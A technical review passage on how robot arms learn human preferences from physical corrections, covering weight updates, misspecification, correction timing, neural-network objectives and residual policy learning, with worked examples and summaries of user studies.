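Suppose the arm then passes over a second table. The height feature measures the distance to whatever table is underneath, and its weight is now −0.35. The optimiser uses the same weight to score paths over the second table, so it produces a low path there too, although nobody has touched the arm since the first table.

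A bent path can't do this because it is only a list of positions, with no record of why they changed. In Losey and O'Malley's method, the path returns to the original after a fixed time, so the cup would be high again by the second table.

A lesson from one table doesn't always apply to the next. Perhaps the first table had a glass top and the person doesn't care about the second. A single weight on height can't represent that difference. If they push the arm up at the second table, the weight rises for both, and the next cup will cross the glass too high. The robot would need a separate feature for glass tables. Bending the path is safer for corrections that are local. When Losey and O'Malley tested it on a haptic device (a small motorised handle that pushes back), people used less force and performed better than with impedance control alone.

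### Relatives in machine learning

Working out an objective from someone's behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The robot usually learns from complete demonstrations, between tasks. One such method, maximum margin planning, uses nearly the same update, with a full demonstration in place of the intended trajectory. Demonstrations are hard to give on an arm with seven joints, because the person has to guide every joint well for the whole task. With a correction, they only have to fix the part that bothers them.

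*Coactive learning* is even more similar. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) developed it for systems such as search engines. The system offers a result, the user returns a slightly better one, and the system adds the difference in features to its weights. This is the same update with a learning rate of 1.

*Regret* is the gap in value between the best possible result and the one the system offered. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that in coactive learning the average regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, and that no method can do better in general. The user doesn't have to supply the best answer, as long as each response closes some fixed fraction of the gap, and the guarantee weakens gradually when responses fall short. To check whether real behaviour is that informative, they used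 the clicks of 16 students to reorder search results. The new order was better in about 60% of searches and worse in about 10%.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied the approach to robot arms, with a similar guarantee. Its robot does better the next time it performs a task. Bajcsy and colleagues instead changed the robot's behaviour during the task, and derived the update from a model of a person pushing.

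The guarantee doesn't fully apply here, because it depends on the person's trajectory being better than the robot's, and the robot generates most of that trajectory itself by spreading the effect of a single push. If the resulting bend makes the cup hit a vase further along, the intended trajectory may be worse than the original, but the robot will still learn from it.

### What the shortcuts cost in simulation

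Losey and colleagues tested the method in a flat simulated world, where a point-shaped robot carried a cup and the simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. They compared the method with a slower solution that kept a full belief about the weight instead of one best estimate, and calculated the value of actions instead of comparing trajectories. They limited the weight to two possible values, 0 and 1, to make the slower solution computable.

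The slower solution learned faster than the fast method and had less regret. When the simulated person behaved exactly as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.55 for the slower solution and 0.62 for the fast method. Losey and colleagues call this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and impedance control.

That is encouraging, but the slower solution also separated estimation from control. The comparison therefore measures how much performance is lost by using a single estimate and switching to trajectories, but not how much is lost because the robot never acts to learn more about what the person wants. With one weight and two possible values, there was little to learn, and the loss could be larger when a robot has many features to sort out.

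The simulated comparison with path bending is better controlled, because both robots used the same formula to spread each push and differed only in what they did with the result. The learning robot needed four corrections before it kept the coffee away from the laptop by itself. The other robot, whose path changed only locally with each correction, needed more.

### The first user study

The ten-person study compared learning against impedance control on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. Both robots used the same controller and differed only in whether the weights changed. After a practice task, each person corrected each robot twice on each of the three tasks (tilt, height and laptop). Bajcsy and colleagues varied which robot people used first, because practice with the first could have affected the results for the second.

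On every trip, they measured the total effort people put into pushing, the time they spent in contact with the arm, and the *task cost*, or how far the relevant feature was from its ideal value. All three were lower with the learning robot. The F statistic, which compares the difference between the robots with the random variation in the data, was 86.3 for effort, 75.5 for contact time and 21.9 for task cost. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 0.0001 in each case.

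These statistics seem to count the 120 trips as the unit of evidence, and there were only ten people. But the questionnaire analysis counted people, and its differences were just as clear:

| Rating, out of 7 (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
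| Response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The last two rows concern predictability, and neither difference was statistically significant. Bajcsy and colleagues had expected the learning robot to be more predictable. One participant said that it "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about", but people found it harder to tell what it was doing while it learned. This makes sense, because an impedance-controlled arm does the same thing every time, while the learning arm's response depends on weights that people can infer only from how hard it pushes back. People also got slightly better with the impedance-controlled arm on their second attempt, but not with the learning one.

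The study shows that people can communicate an objective to a robot by pushing it. It is weaker evidence that a robot can learn what people want, because the researchers showed everyone the ideal path beforehand. At home, people may not know exactly what they want until they see the robot do it wrong, and they may change their minds halfway through. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, which probably made it easier for them to guess how the robot would treat a push.

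The choice of measures also favored the learning robot somewhat. Task cost covered only the feature that needed correcting, so it would have missed a cup that stayed low but followed a strange path. The learning robot was also compared only with one that couldn't learn at all. Nobody in the study used a robot that bends its path, so the evidence that learning an objective works better than bending the path comes from simulation.

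The most serious limit is that this worked only because the robot already had the right feature on its list. Without that feature, it would have changed the wrong weight with the same confidence. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reduces the damage by estimating how well the robot's features can explain a push before learning from it.

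Even with the right features, a weighted sum may be too simple. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) used 876 corrections from the 120-person study to train two scoring functions, a weighted sum and a small neural network, to score each corrected motion above the motion it replaced. Wang then used both functions to infer where the person wanted the object to go. The weighted sum had an error of 1.57 and the network 0.07, where 0 is perfect. The choice of features may explain part of this gap, because they described things like the steadiness and direction of the motion, which may suit a weighted sum less well than the height of a cup. Neither function has yet been used to control a robot.

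## Interpreting corrections that are noisy, partial or hard to explain

The basic update assumes that the person meant every change they made to the robot's path. But hands slip, and people often care about things that aren't on the robot's list of features.

### When one push changes two features

Suppose the coffee-carrying robot also has a feature for tilt, with a weight of −0.50 because the cup should stay upright. The weight on height starts at 0. Someone pushes the arm down and tips the cup a little. The intended trajectory is 0.30 lower than the planned one and 0.10 more tilted, so the two feature changes have sizes (0.30, 0.10).

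Losey and colleagues call the basic update *all-at-once* learning, because it changes the weight of every feature that the push altered. Their alternative, *one-at-a-time* learning, assumes that the person meant to correct a single feature and updates only the one that changed most. With a learning rate of 1, the two methods give:

| | Weight on height | Weight on tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −0.50 |
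| All-at-once | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| One-at-a-time | −0.30 | −0.50 |

Both robots will now carry the cup lower, but the all-at-once robot also puts less weight on avoiding tilt, which could spill the coffee. Five pushes like this one would bring that weight to zero.

Picking the feature that changes most is a shortcut. In the full version, the robot works out how its best trajectory would shift if each weight changed, then picks the weight whose shift best matches the push. That takes too long to compute during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot chooses again at every time step, so a person can still correct several features in one trip.

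The shortcut works only if the features have comparable scales. If the designer had measured tilt in units a quarter of the size, the same push would be recorded as (0.30, 0.40), and the robot would learn only about tilt. Rescaling doesn't help when the person's slip really is larger than the change they intended.

Losey and colleagues first compared the methods in simulation, with features for path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The simulated person wanted the cup lower but tended to also pull it towards their own body. On average, they had to correct the all-at-once robot for 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot for 3.56. Much of the extra correction undid what the all-at-once robot had wrongly learned about distance from the person. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two methods performed identically.

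The simulation suited one-at-a-time learning because only one weight needed to change. The results were less clear in a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot carried the cup too high in one task, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which features the robot knew about and how it would interpret their pushes.

When both features were wrong, one-at-a-time learning produced weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, it disturbed the cup's tilt less, but its final path was further from the right height than with all-at-once learning (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues call this surprising, and it is a problem for a method that assumes people correct one feature at a time. A plausible explanation is that pushes sometimes changed the tilt more than the height. The robot would then have learned only about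 tilt, and nothing from the downward part of the push.

Across both tasks, the robot that learned one feature at a time made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo their corrections. But the researchers found no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed, and no overall difference in the quality of the path the arm followed. Learning one feature at a time looks like the better choice when several features need correcting, mainly because of what the robot retains for the next trip.

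### When the right feature is missing

Neither method helps if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot doesn't track its distance from people. The push also lowers the arm slightly. Height is the only one of the robot's features that changed, so the robot learns to carry the cup lower. This is *misspecification*, which means no objective the robot can represent matches what the person wants.

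In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) propose that the robot check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change it observed. Someone who wants the cup lower will push mostly downwards. If a person pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, they probably wanted something else.

To measure this, they add a number β to the model of how people push:

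probability of a push ∝ e^(β × value of the push)

The basic method in effect fixes β at 1. A large β describes a person who nearly always picks the best push, and a β of 0 describes one whose pushes are random. The robot estimates β from each push and uses it as its confidence that it understands the correction:

β = k / (2 × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest sufficient push²))

The smallest sufficient push is the gentlest one that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. k is the number of independent directions of a push. It is 7 for a seven-joint arm when the robot measures the push as a torque at each joint.

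In a hypothetical flat world, a push can only go down or sideways, so k is 2. The robot's only relevant feature is height, which a sideways push doesn't affect.

| What the person wanted | Force down | Force sideways | Smallest sufficient push | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lower cup | 4 N | 1 N | 4 N | 2 / (2 × (17 − 16)) = 1 |
| More distance from their body | 1 N | 4 N | 1 N | 2 / (2 × (17 − 1)) ≈ 0.06 |

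Both pushes are equally strong, but the robot's confidence is 16 times lower for the second. It then scales its update accordingly:

new weights = old weights + α × relevance × (feature totals of intended trajectory − feature totals of planned trajectory)

Relevance is a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the correction concerns a feature on the list. At 1 the robot applies the basic update, and at 0 it learns nothing from the correction.

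To find out which values of β indicate relevant pushes, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting an arm that carried a cup. Each person tried to change the arm's height, its distance from them or the cup's angle. The researchers then analysed the same pushes as if the robot's model included only some of these features, so a push could be relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another. Relevant pushes had higher values of β on average (p = 0.0017), while irrelevant ones clustered near zero. The irrelevant pushes still noticeably changed the features that were in the model, so a robot using the basic update would have learned something false from them.

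Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study, also with 12 people, in which the feature that needed correcting was either on the robot's list of features or missing from it. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot's path stayed significantly closer to the one people wanted than the basic robot's did (p = 0.001). When it was on the list, they found no difference (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it any better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This would be expected, because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing. To learn what people wanted, the robot would have to add a feature, perhaps with a neural network.

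### When the robot discounts a justified push

A robot that learns less from pushes it can't explain may also ignore people who are right. If the person who wants a lower cup pushes twice as hard in the same direction, the forces become 8 newtons down and 2 sideways, and the formula lowers β from 1 to 0.25. The robot therefore becomes less confident when the person pushes harder, which is worrying because people tend to do that when a robot has just ignored them.

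Clumsy pushes cause the same problem. Values of β for relevant corrections varied widely in the recordings, because some people corrected the arm more efficiently than others. Someone who has a tremor or can reach the arm from only one side may push inefficiently every time. The user study couldn't reveal this weakness, because its participants were aged 18 to 30, had seen the desired path and had practised first.

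The robot's judgment of whether a correction is relevant also depends on how common it assumes relevant corrections are. Bobu and colleagues assume that relevant and irrelevant corrections are equally common. Suppose a clumsy push has a value of β that is three times as common among irrelevant corrections as among relevant ones. The robot then gives the push a 25% chance of being relevant, and the person needs about four such pushes to teach it what one should have taught it. If 90% of corrections in that home are relevant, the push's chance of being relevant is actually 75%.

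The robot can also be too confident that it understands a correction. If someone pushes the arm straight down because it is blocking their view of the television, β will be high and the robot will learn that they want the cup low. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a longer version of the same work, acknowledges this limit and predicts that the problem will grow as robots get richer sets of objectives, because almost any single push will then fit one of them. Only varied corrections can expose the error, because eventually no single objective will fit them all.

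When a robot has low confidence in its interpretation of a correction, it has good reason to leave the weights alone, but not to carry on as before. After several unexplained pushes in the same place, it should conclude that its list of features is missing something and ask what is wrong.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

A robot can also be unsure which weights are right even when all the necessary features are on its list. In the Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley use for this, a *gain* takes the place of the fixed learning rate. In the simplest case, with one weight that directly sets the size of its feature,

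gain = uncertainty / (uncertainty + noise in the person's corrections)

Uncertainty here means the variance of the estimate. If both quantities start at 1, the gain is 0.5, and the first correction halves the uncertainty. The next two gains are 0.33 and 0.25, so the same correction moves the weight half as far if it comes third instead of first. Losey and O'Malley also add a little uncertainty before each correction, because people's preferences drift. This keeps the gain from shrinking to zero.

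If the robot is still unsure about the table, as in the earlier laptop example, it can set up the next trip to learn more from a correction. In simulations, Losey and O'Malley had the robot search for the laptop position or starting point that would leave it least uncertain. It could do this before anyone pushed, because in this filter the drop in uncertainty doesn't depend on what the correction is.

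That is convenient for planning but dangerous when a feature is missing. If someone pushes the arm away from their body three times, the robot becomes more certain about the weight on height each time, however badly height explains the pushes. The filter measures uncertainty about which weights are right, but it assumes that some set of weights is right. The longer version of Bobu and colleagues' work avoids this by keeping a joint belief about the weights and β. If β is low for every set of weights, this shows that the robot's list of features is inadequate. The full calculation is too slow to run during a push, so the robot has to approximate it.

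Asking the person is often simpler. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that looks for features its training examples leave ambiguous. For example, if a few demonstrations pass a laptop at different distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may not have shown what they wanted. The robot names the feature and asks for a new demonstration that addresses it. In a user study with a Franka arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot move or getting no guidance.

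### Corrections that belong together

The basic update treats each correction as separate evidence. But someone pushing the cup down may accidentally tip it and twist it upright a moment later, and the two movements make sense only when considered together.

With the figures from the earlier example, and ignoring any replanning in between, the all-at-once robot first raises its weight on tilt from −0.50 to −0.40, and the twist then brings it back to −0.50. The final weights are right, but the robot's penalty for tilting the coffee was briefly too small. The one-at-a-time robot ignores the accidental tilt but learns from the twist that repairs it, so its weight ends at −0.60, a stronger penalty on tilt than the person wants.

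In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li and colleagues studied a harder case in which two robot arms carry a bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. A person can move only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the right side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second one restores its shape. If the robot interprets only the first push, it will conclude that the person doesn't mind a crushed bag.

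Their method scores the whole sequence under each objective the robot is considering:

sequence score = total score of the trajectories after each correction − penalty for the person's effort

The score gives more weight to later trajectories but still includes earlier ones, because people avoid crushing the groceries even on the way to a good result. The robot then compares this score with the best possible score for the same objective and number of corrections.

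Comparing a sequence's score with the best possible score can change which objective the robot infers. Suppose a sequence of corrections scores 8 under objective A, where the best possible score is 9, and 10 under objective B, where the best is 15. The sequence scores higher under B, but a person who wanted B could have done far better. Its probability is proportional to e^(−1) under A and e^(−5) under B, so if the two objectives were equally likely beforehand, A is now about 55 times as likely as B. Finding the best possible sequence is slow because the search covers both when to push and how, so Li and colleagues compute the best scores in advance for a limited set of objectives.

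They tested the method with nine people, who each corrected the two arms five times. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates:

| How the robot interpreted the corrections | Correct objective identified |
|---|---|
| As a linked sequence | 82% |
| Only by the final trajectory | 53% |
| Each one separately | 31% |

Treating the corrections separately was no better than guessing, which would succeed 33% of the time. However, the task was designed to have linked corrections, and most tasks are easier. In a browser game with 15 people and one simulated robot, using only the final trajectory worked about as well as using the sequence of corrections. Using only the final trajectory worked less well than using the sequence when people had to correct two robots. It also requires all the corrections to be finished, so it can't help during the current trip.

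### What the moment of intervention reveals

A robot can also learn from when people step in. If someone watches the arm for three seconds and then grabs it, they probably found the first two seconds acceptable.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* provides the largest body of evidence on timing, from a study of 120 people. Participants watched a seven-joint Kinova arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. When they disagreed with what it was doing, they took hold of the gripper and moved it, and the arm gave way under admittance control. However, the analysis used only the timing of the corrections and the movement of the gripper, so it provides little evidence about what the force of a push means.

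The researchers tested whether timing helps a robot work out where the person wants the shape to go. When a correction starts, the robot knows where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they began to move it. Adding the time of the intervention made the robot's estimate of the goal more accurate, except when the researchers included corrections from the very end of the movement. Timing didn't help once the person had let go, because by then the gripper was usually close to the right hole. Early estimates could still be useful because they would let the robot start helping while the person is still pushing.

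In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald used the same data to learn from the robot's behaviour before the correction. They assumed that the person sees the motion as getting steadily worse until they intervene. A neural network learned to score each moment above the one that followed it. A second network used these scores to predict the time until the person stepped in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. Scores learned only from what people did after stepping in gave errors of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds.

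The behaviour before the correction also contained a lot of information about the goal. The network trained on it had an error of 0.16, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.07 for the network trained on the corrections. Wang and Fitzgerald's methods worked about as well on people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

Their 876 corrections are about a quarter of the 3,585 in the full data set, because they left out any that began in the last tenth of the planned movement. Many people waited until the arm had almost finished before correcting it, so a robot that treated everything before a late correction as acceptable would often be wrong.

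### How the robot's record changes the corrections

How soon people step in also depends on how well the robot has been doing. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise 64 placements with the same kind of arm. The robot's plan was correct in 75% of placements for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. Its motion was *predictable* (short and direct), *legible* (exaggerated to make the goal obvious early) or deliberately misleading. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, although it wasn't.

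People corrected the competent robot more readily than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and let more of its mistakes pass. People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's planned failures and 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the competent robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one. When the motion was predictable or legible, they stepped in about a second earlier with the competent robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

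If the same is true of a single robot as it improves, the corrections people give it will change in meaning. A push in the first week might mean that the cup is about to hit something, and the same push a month later might mean that it is a centimetre too high. A robot with a fixed learning rate would react equally strongly to both. The study didn't test whether corrections change in this way, since each person saw only one level of competence.

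Legible motion had less effect than the researchers expected. It didn't significantly change how often people missed a failure or corrected a success. The researchers found some support for the idea that people trade effort against precision, since corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise. But the relationship was weak, and even weaker when an incompetent robot moved legibly, so a robot shouldn't assume that a long, hard push is accurate.

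Each combination of competence and motion had only ten people. The 120-person data set also grew out of this study, so the two probably overlap and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### What silence means

Wang and colleagues warn against treating every trip without a correction as approval, especially for competent robots. They report that 7.1% of the competent robot's uncorrected placements were planned failures, compared with 4.1% for the incompetent one.

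These two percentages don't fit the rest of their results. In 64 placements, the incompetent robot plans 48 failures and 16 successes. At the reported rates, people would leave about 5.4 of the failures and 15.7 of the successes uncorrected, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected placements would be failures. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. The general warning still holds, but on these figures it applies mostly to robots that often fail, because people can correct nearly nine in ten of such a robot's mistakes and still leave many failures among the uncorrected placements.

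These participants were also unusually likely to correct the robot by hand. They had to be able to stand for up to an hour, they had practised moving the arm, and they expected a bonus for each success. None of the correction studies described here tested people who were tired, afraid or unable to reach the robot.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the person liking how it carries the cup, and then completes a trip without being corrected.

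| Person | Silent if they like it | Silent if they don't | Robot's belief should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and able to reach | 98% | 10% | 91% |
| Tired | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| Unable to reach | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Afraid of the arm | 80% | 95% | 46% |

A lack of corrections is only weak evidence that a person approves of the robot's movement if they are tired, and it is no evidence if they can't reach the arm. If they are afraid, it can even signal a problem, because someone who dares to touch the arm only when it is moving slowly and gently won't correct it when it moves fast or roughly.

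The basic method applies the same penalty for effort to every person at all times. If the robot used that penalty to interpret a lack of corrections, it would assume that someone too tired to correct it was satisfied. The basic method avoids this mistake only because it ignores periods without corrections.

A reasonable compromise is to count silence as approval only when the robot has reason to think the person would have objected to a motion they disliked, for instance because they are within reach and corrected the robot a few minutes ago. Someone who has stopped pushing after a long session, or who never could push, needs another way to object, such as a spoken command or a switch by their hand.

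## Learning from corrections when the robot runs a neural network

The methods described so far depend on a hand-written list of features, such as the cup's height, its tilt and its distance from a laptop. But people care about many other things in a home, and some preferences depend on combinations of features. Someone may mind an open cup passing over the laptop but not a closed one, and "distance from the laptop" can't represent that difference. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024) describes a factory arm that has to attach chair legs but has no feature for the angle of a leg.

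People's corrections can serve as training examples for a neural network. The network can measure one new feature, replace the whole objective, or be the policy that moves the robot.

| What people train | Human input in the experiments below | What they can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A new feature | About 10 guided movements per feature | The feature's weight, and a map of where its value is high |
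| A neural-network objective | 6 to 20 demonstrations, corrections and rankings per task | The score of any given trajectory, and the planned path before the robot moves |
| A policy | 8 to 50 corrected attempts per task, on top of 55 to 150 demonstrations | Mostly just what the robot does when it runs |

### Teaching a missing feature

In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for instance from directly above the laptop to one side of it. This movement is called a *feature trace*. A network learns to give each position a value that falls steadily along every trace. The robot then adds the network to its list of features and learns a weight for it in the usual way.

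People can still read the weight as a single number, but they can't be sure what the new feature measures. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested a scene where a cup stood beside the laptop and only the laptop mattered. When the traces came from moving the robot, every network they tried gave high values near both objects, because moving away from one also meant moving away from the other.

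They then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop. One of their networks, which receives the gripper's position relative to each object, learned to avoid roughly the right area. Two others, which had to infer those relative positions, marked too wide an area, and FERL's network didn't connect the feature to the laptop at all. The researchers produced the traces themselves, so ordinary users might give less useful ones.

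Feature traces are also awkward to give on a real arm, because teaching it not to carry coffee over a laptop requires someone to start by holding the coffee over the laptop. Ngui and colleagues avoid this by using a virtual arm in extended reality.

### Learning the whole objective

Mehta and Losey drop the list of features and train a network to score every state the robot can be in. A trajectory's score is the sum of the scores along it. The network learns from comparisons, using this formula:

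probability that A is better than B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that A is better. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability whenever a person has indicated that A is better.

Each kind of human input supplies different comparisons:

- After a full *demonstration*, the robot bends the path in random ways and treats the person's version as better than the bent ones.
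- After a *correction*, the robot treats the corrected stretch as better than its own original stretch, and also as better than bent copies of the correction.
- After a *ranking*, the robot compares only the trajectories that the person ranked, because the preferred one may still be poor.

The robot adds up the errors from all these comparisons and retrains after every new input. It trains three networks with different starting values, and can look for pairs of trajectories on which the networks disagree and ask the person to choose. A trajectory optimiser then finds the path with the best average score, as it would with a weighted sum.

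The bent copies give the robot many comparisons from one correction, but using them assumes that the person's movement was better than anything close to it. If someone pushes the cup down and tips it by accident, some of the bent copies will keep the cup more upright than the correction did, but the network will still learn to score them lower.

Fifteen people tested the combined method on a Franka arm. Five taught the arm to carry a cup close to a table, five taught it to keep its distance from them, and five taught it to scoop and pour. Each person also taught the same task with three other learning methods, and gave six inputs with each of the four methods. With the combined method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings.

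The combined method had significantly lower regret than all three alternatives on the distance task. On the other two tasks, it beat two of the alternatives but not *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy people's movements. Participants rated it the best learner, but didn't find it significantly easier to teach. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the network and how much from mixing inputs, because none of the other robots received all three kinds of input. Two of those robots also took over 15 minutes to teach and train instead of about 10, which may have annoyed people.

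Mehta and Losey compared their network with FERL and with a coactive method that used a fixed list of features, giving each 20 inputs from simulated users. When the robot had all the right features, the network did no better than the other methods, and it did worse than both on the cup-angle task. When the robot had none of them, the network beat both methods on all three tasks, even though FERL received 10 extra feature traces for each missing feature. Good features are therefore still worth having, and designers can supply them to the network as extra inputs.

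The drawback is that nobody can read what the network has learned. An engineer can use a weight of −0.35 on height to predict what the robot will do at the next table, but can't make such predictions from a network's internal numbers and has to try out trajectories and look at their scores. The robot still plans a path that people can inspect before it moves.

### Nudging a policy while it runs

When a robot runs a policy and has no objective to revise, the simplest way to improve the policy is to train it on what people did when they corrected the robot. *DAgger* (dataset aggregation) is a family of methods that collect this data in situations the robot's own policy leads to, because good demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from the robot's mistakes.

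In the usual version, the person takes over completely. If the robot is pressing on something when they do, they have to match its force at once or the arm will jerk. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, let the person nudge the arm while the policy keeps running. The person holds a handle near the gripper and presses a key to mark when each correction starts and ends. An admittance controller ties the arm to the policy's planned path with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady 10-newton push moves it about a centimetre off that path. The person can feel where the policy is moving the arm and add only as much correction as is needed.

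A second, much smaller network then learns the additions, while the original policy stays frozen:

commanded motion = policy's motion + learned correction

The second network also predicts how much force the robot should feel from its surroundings. If someone leans on the arm to press a book against a shelf, the arm hardly moves, so a robot that copied only the movement would press too gently. The original policy makes a new plan once a second from camera images and the arm's position. The second network also receives force readings and runs at 50 hertz, so it can react to contact much faster.

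Xu and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, the robot slid its fingers under books lying on a shelf and stood them upright. In the other, it threaded a thin belt around two pulleys. They trained each original policy on 150 demonstrations, then collected 50 corrected attempts. Over 20 trials per task, success rose from 40% to 100% with the books and from 20% to 70% with the belt. The paper's reported gain of "over 50%" is therefore in percentage points, and the belt task gained exactly 50.

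Both the nudging and the force data seem to matter. When the same kind of network learned from takeovers instead, it succeeded 45 percentage points less often with the books and 30 points less often with the belt. The best method without force data succeeded 45 and 20 points less often. But the belt result is fragile. Xu and colleagues tried the second network with and without the policy's planned motion as an input, and reported the better version for each task. The other version succeeded only 25% of the time on the belt. They also recommend starting with a policy that already succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time.

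Pausing the policy can work too. In *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), the operator holds a button to pause it and then guides the arm by hand. The robot uses these corrections in *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by a reward. With the same controller, hand guiding needed 34% to 64% fewer interventions than a SpaceMouse, and final success rates were similar. A SpaceMouse is a desktop knob that people push and twist to steer a robot. One trained operator gave all the corrections, and three of the four tasks had a single training run per method.

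The system also limits the guided arm to speeds and accelerations that the policy can reproduce. Otherwise, a person could easily demonstrate a movement that the robot can't copy.

These methods need someone to watch the robot. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes a robot that calls for help when the contact force differs from its prediction, so one expert can supervise several robots. That suits insertion tasks, but an arm carrying coffee over a laptop wouldn't call for help because it would measure no unusual force.

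### Using corrections to limit a search

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, also add a learned motion to a frozen policy. They use 8 to 10 human-corrected attempts per task to limit what the robot may try during reinforcement learning, but the robot never copies the corrections.

The corrections first determine *when* the robot may depart from its policy. A classifier learns to recognise the five time steps before each correction began. It switched on in all 10 test runs without a person. A classifier trained on the corrections themselves never switched on in those runs, because the person had already changed the situation by the time its training data began.

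The corrections also determine which motions the robot may try. The arm has seven joints, but people's corrections moved them together in a few patterns. Two or three of these, depending on the task, accounted for at least 96% of the corrections' squared size, so the robot may add only combinations of those patterns. During practice, it picks one pattern, moves a little way along it or in the opposite direction, and records whether the task succeeds. It then uses reinforcement learning to work out which motion to add.

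Singh and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid's right arm, which stacked trays, put a marker in a narrow groove and stacked cups. Each task had 12 trials:

| Successes out of 12 | Trays | Marker | Cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Copying the corrections | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Corrections limit the search | 12 | 7 | 8 |

On average, success rose from 33% to 75%, while copying did slightly worse than leaving the policy alone. Xu and colleagues' robot copied corrections successfully, but it had about five times as many corrected attempts and learned from force as well as motion. Singh and colleagues used a SpaceMouse, so nobody felt what the arm was doing. Their copying network could also move all seven joints freely, which put it at a disadvantage. A fairer version, limited to the same patterns, still chose much larger motions than reinforcement learning did, but Singh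 and colleagues didn't report how often it succeeded.

Reinforcement learning can improve on a clumsy correction, but only according to the reward, which here measured whether the task succeeded. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their face while it is reaching for the groove. The reward doesn't depend on how close the arm gets to the face. The robot would learn to experiment with sideways motion at that point, and it would try both directions, including back towards the face. The method suits corrections that help the robot finish its task, but it could be dangerous when a correction is meant to protect someone.

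### Why copied corrections are hard to predict

Copying a correction can also fail when the scene changes. Suppose someone pushes the coffee arm to the left as it passes their laptop. A robot with a laptop feature will then go around the laptop wherever it is. A policy trained on the push has learned to move left when the camera image looks like this one. If the laptop is on the left tomorrow, the policy might go around it, ignore it or carry the coffee straight over it. The recorded motion is consistent with all three, and engineers can't tell which will happen by inspecting the network.

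Xu and colleagues' robot also stood up books that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that the correction carries over to new books on the same shelf, but it is little evidence of how the robot would behave with a different shelf or a person's hand in the gap. The robot therefore needs new tests after each update.

### Corrections to large robot models

*Vision-language-action models* are large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They can do many tasks, but not always the way someone wants. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) tested one such model, π0.5, on simulated tasks with a stated preference about how to move or which skill to use. Without extra training, π0.5 completed at least 97.5% of the tasks but followed the preference only about a quarter of the time.

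These models also rely mainly on vision. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Never Too Late for Force*, added force sensing to π0.5 through a copy of the part that produces movements. The new force connection started at zero, so the model behaved as before until training began. After training on human corrections, its best score for inserting a book was 0.6 out of 1, compared with 0.4 for the same model trained on corrections without force.

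Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, try to recover the reason for a correction. The person takes control, fixes the mistake and describes it, for example by saying that the mug should stay upright when the robot places it on a plate. A vision-language model then writes a small program with this form:

cost = gate × (how badly the motion breaks the rule + λ × how badly it serves the task)

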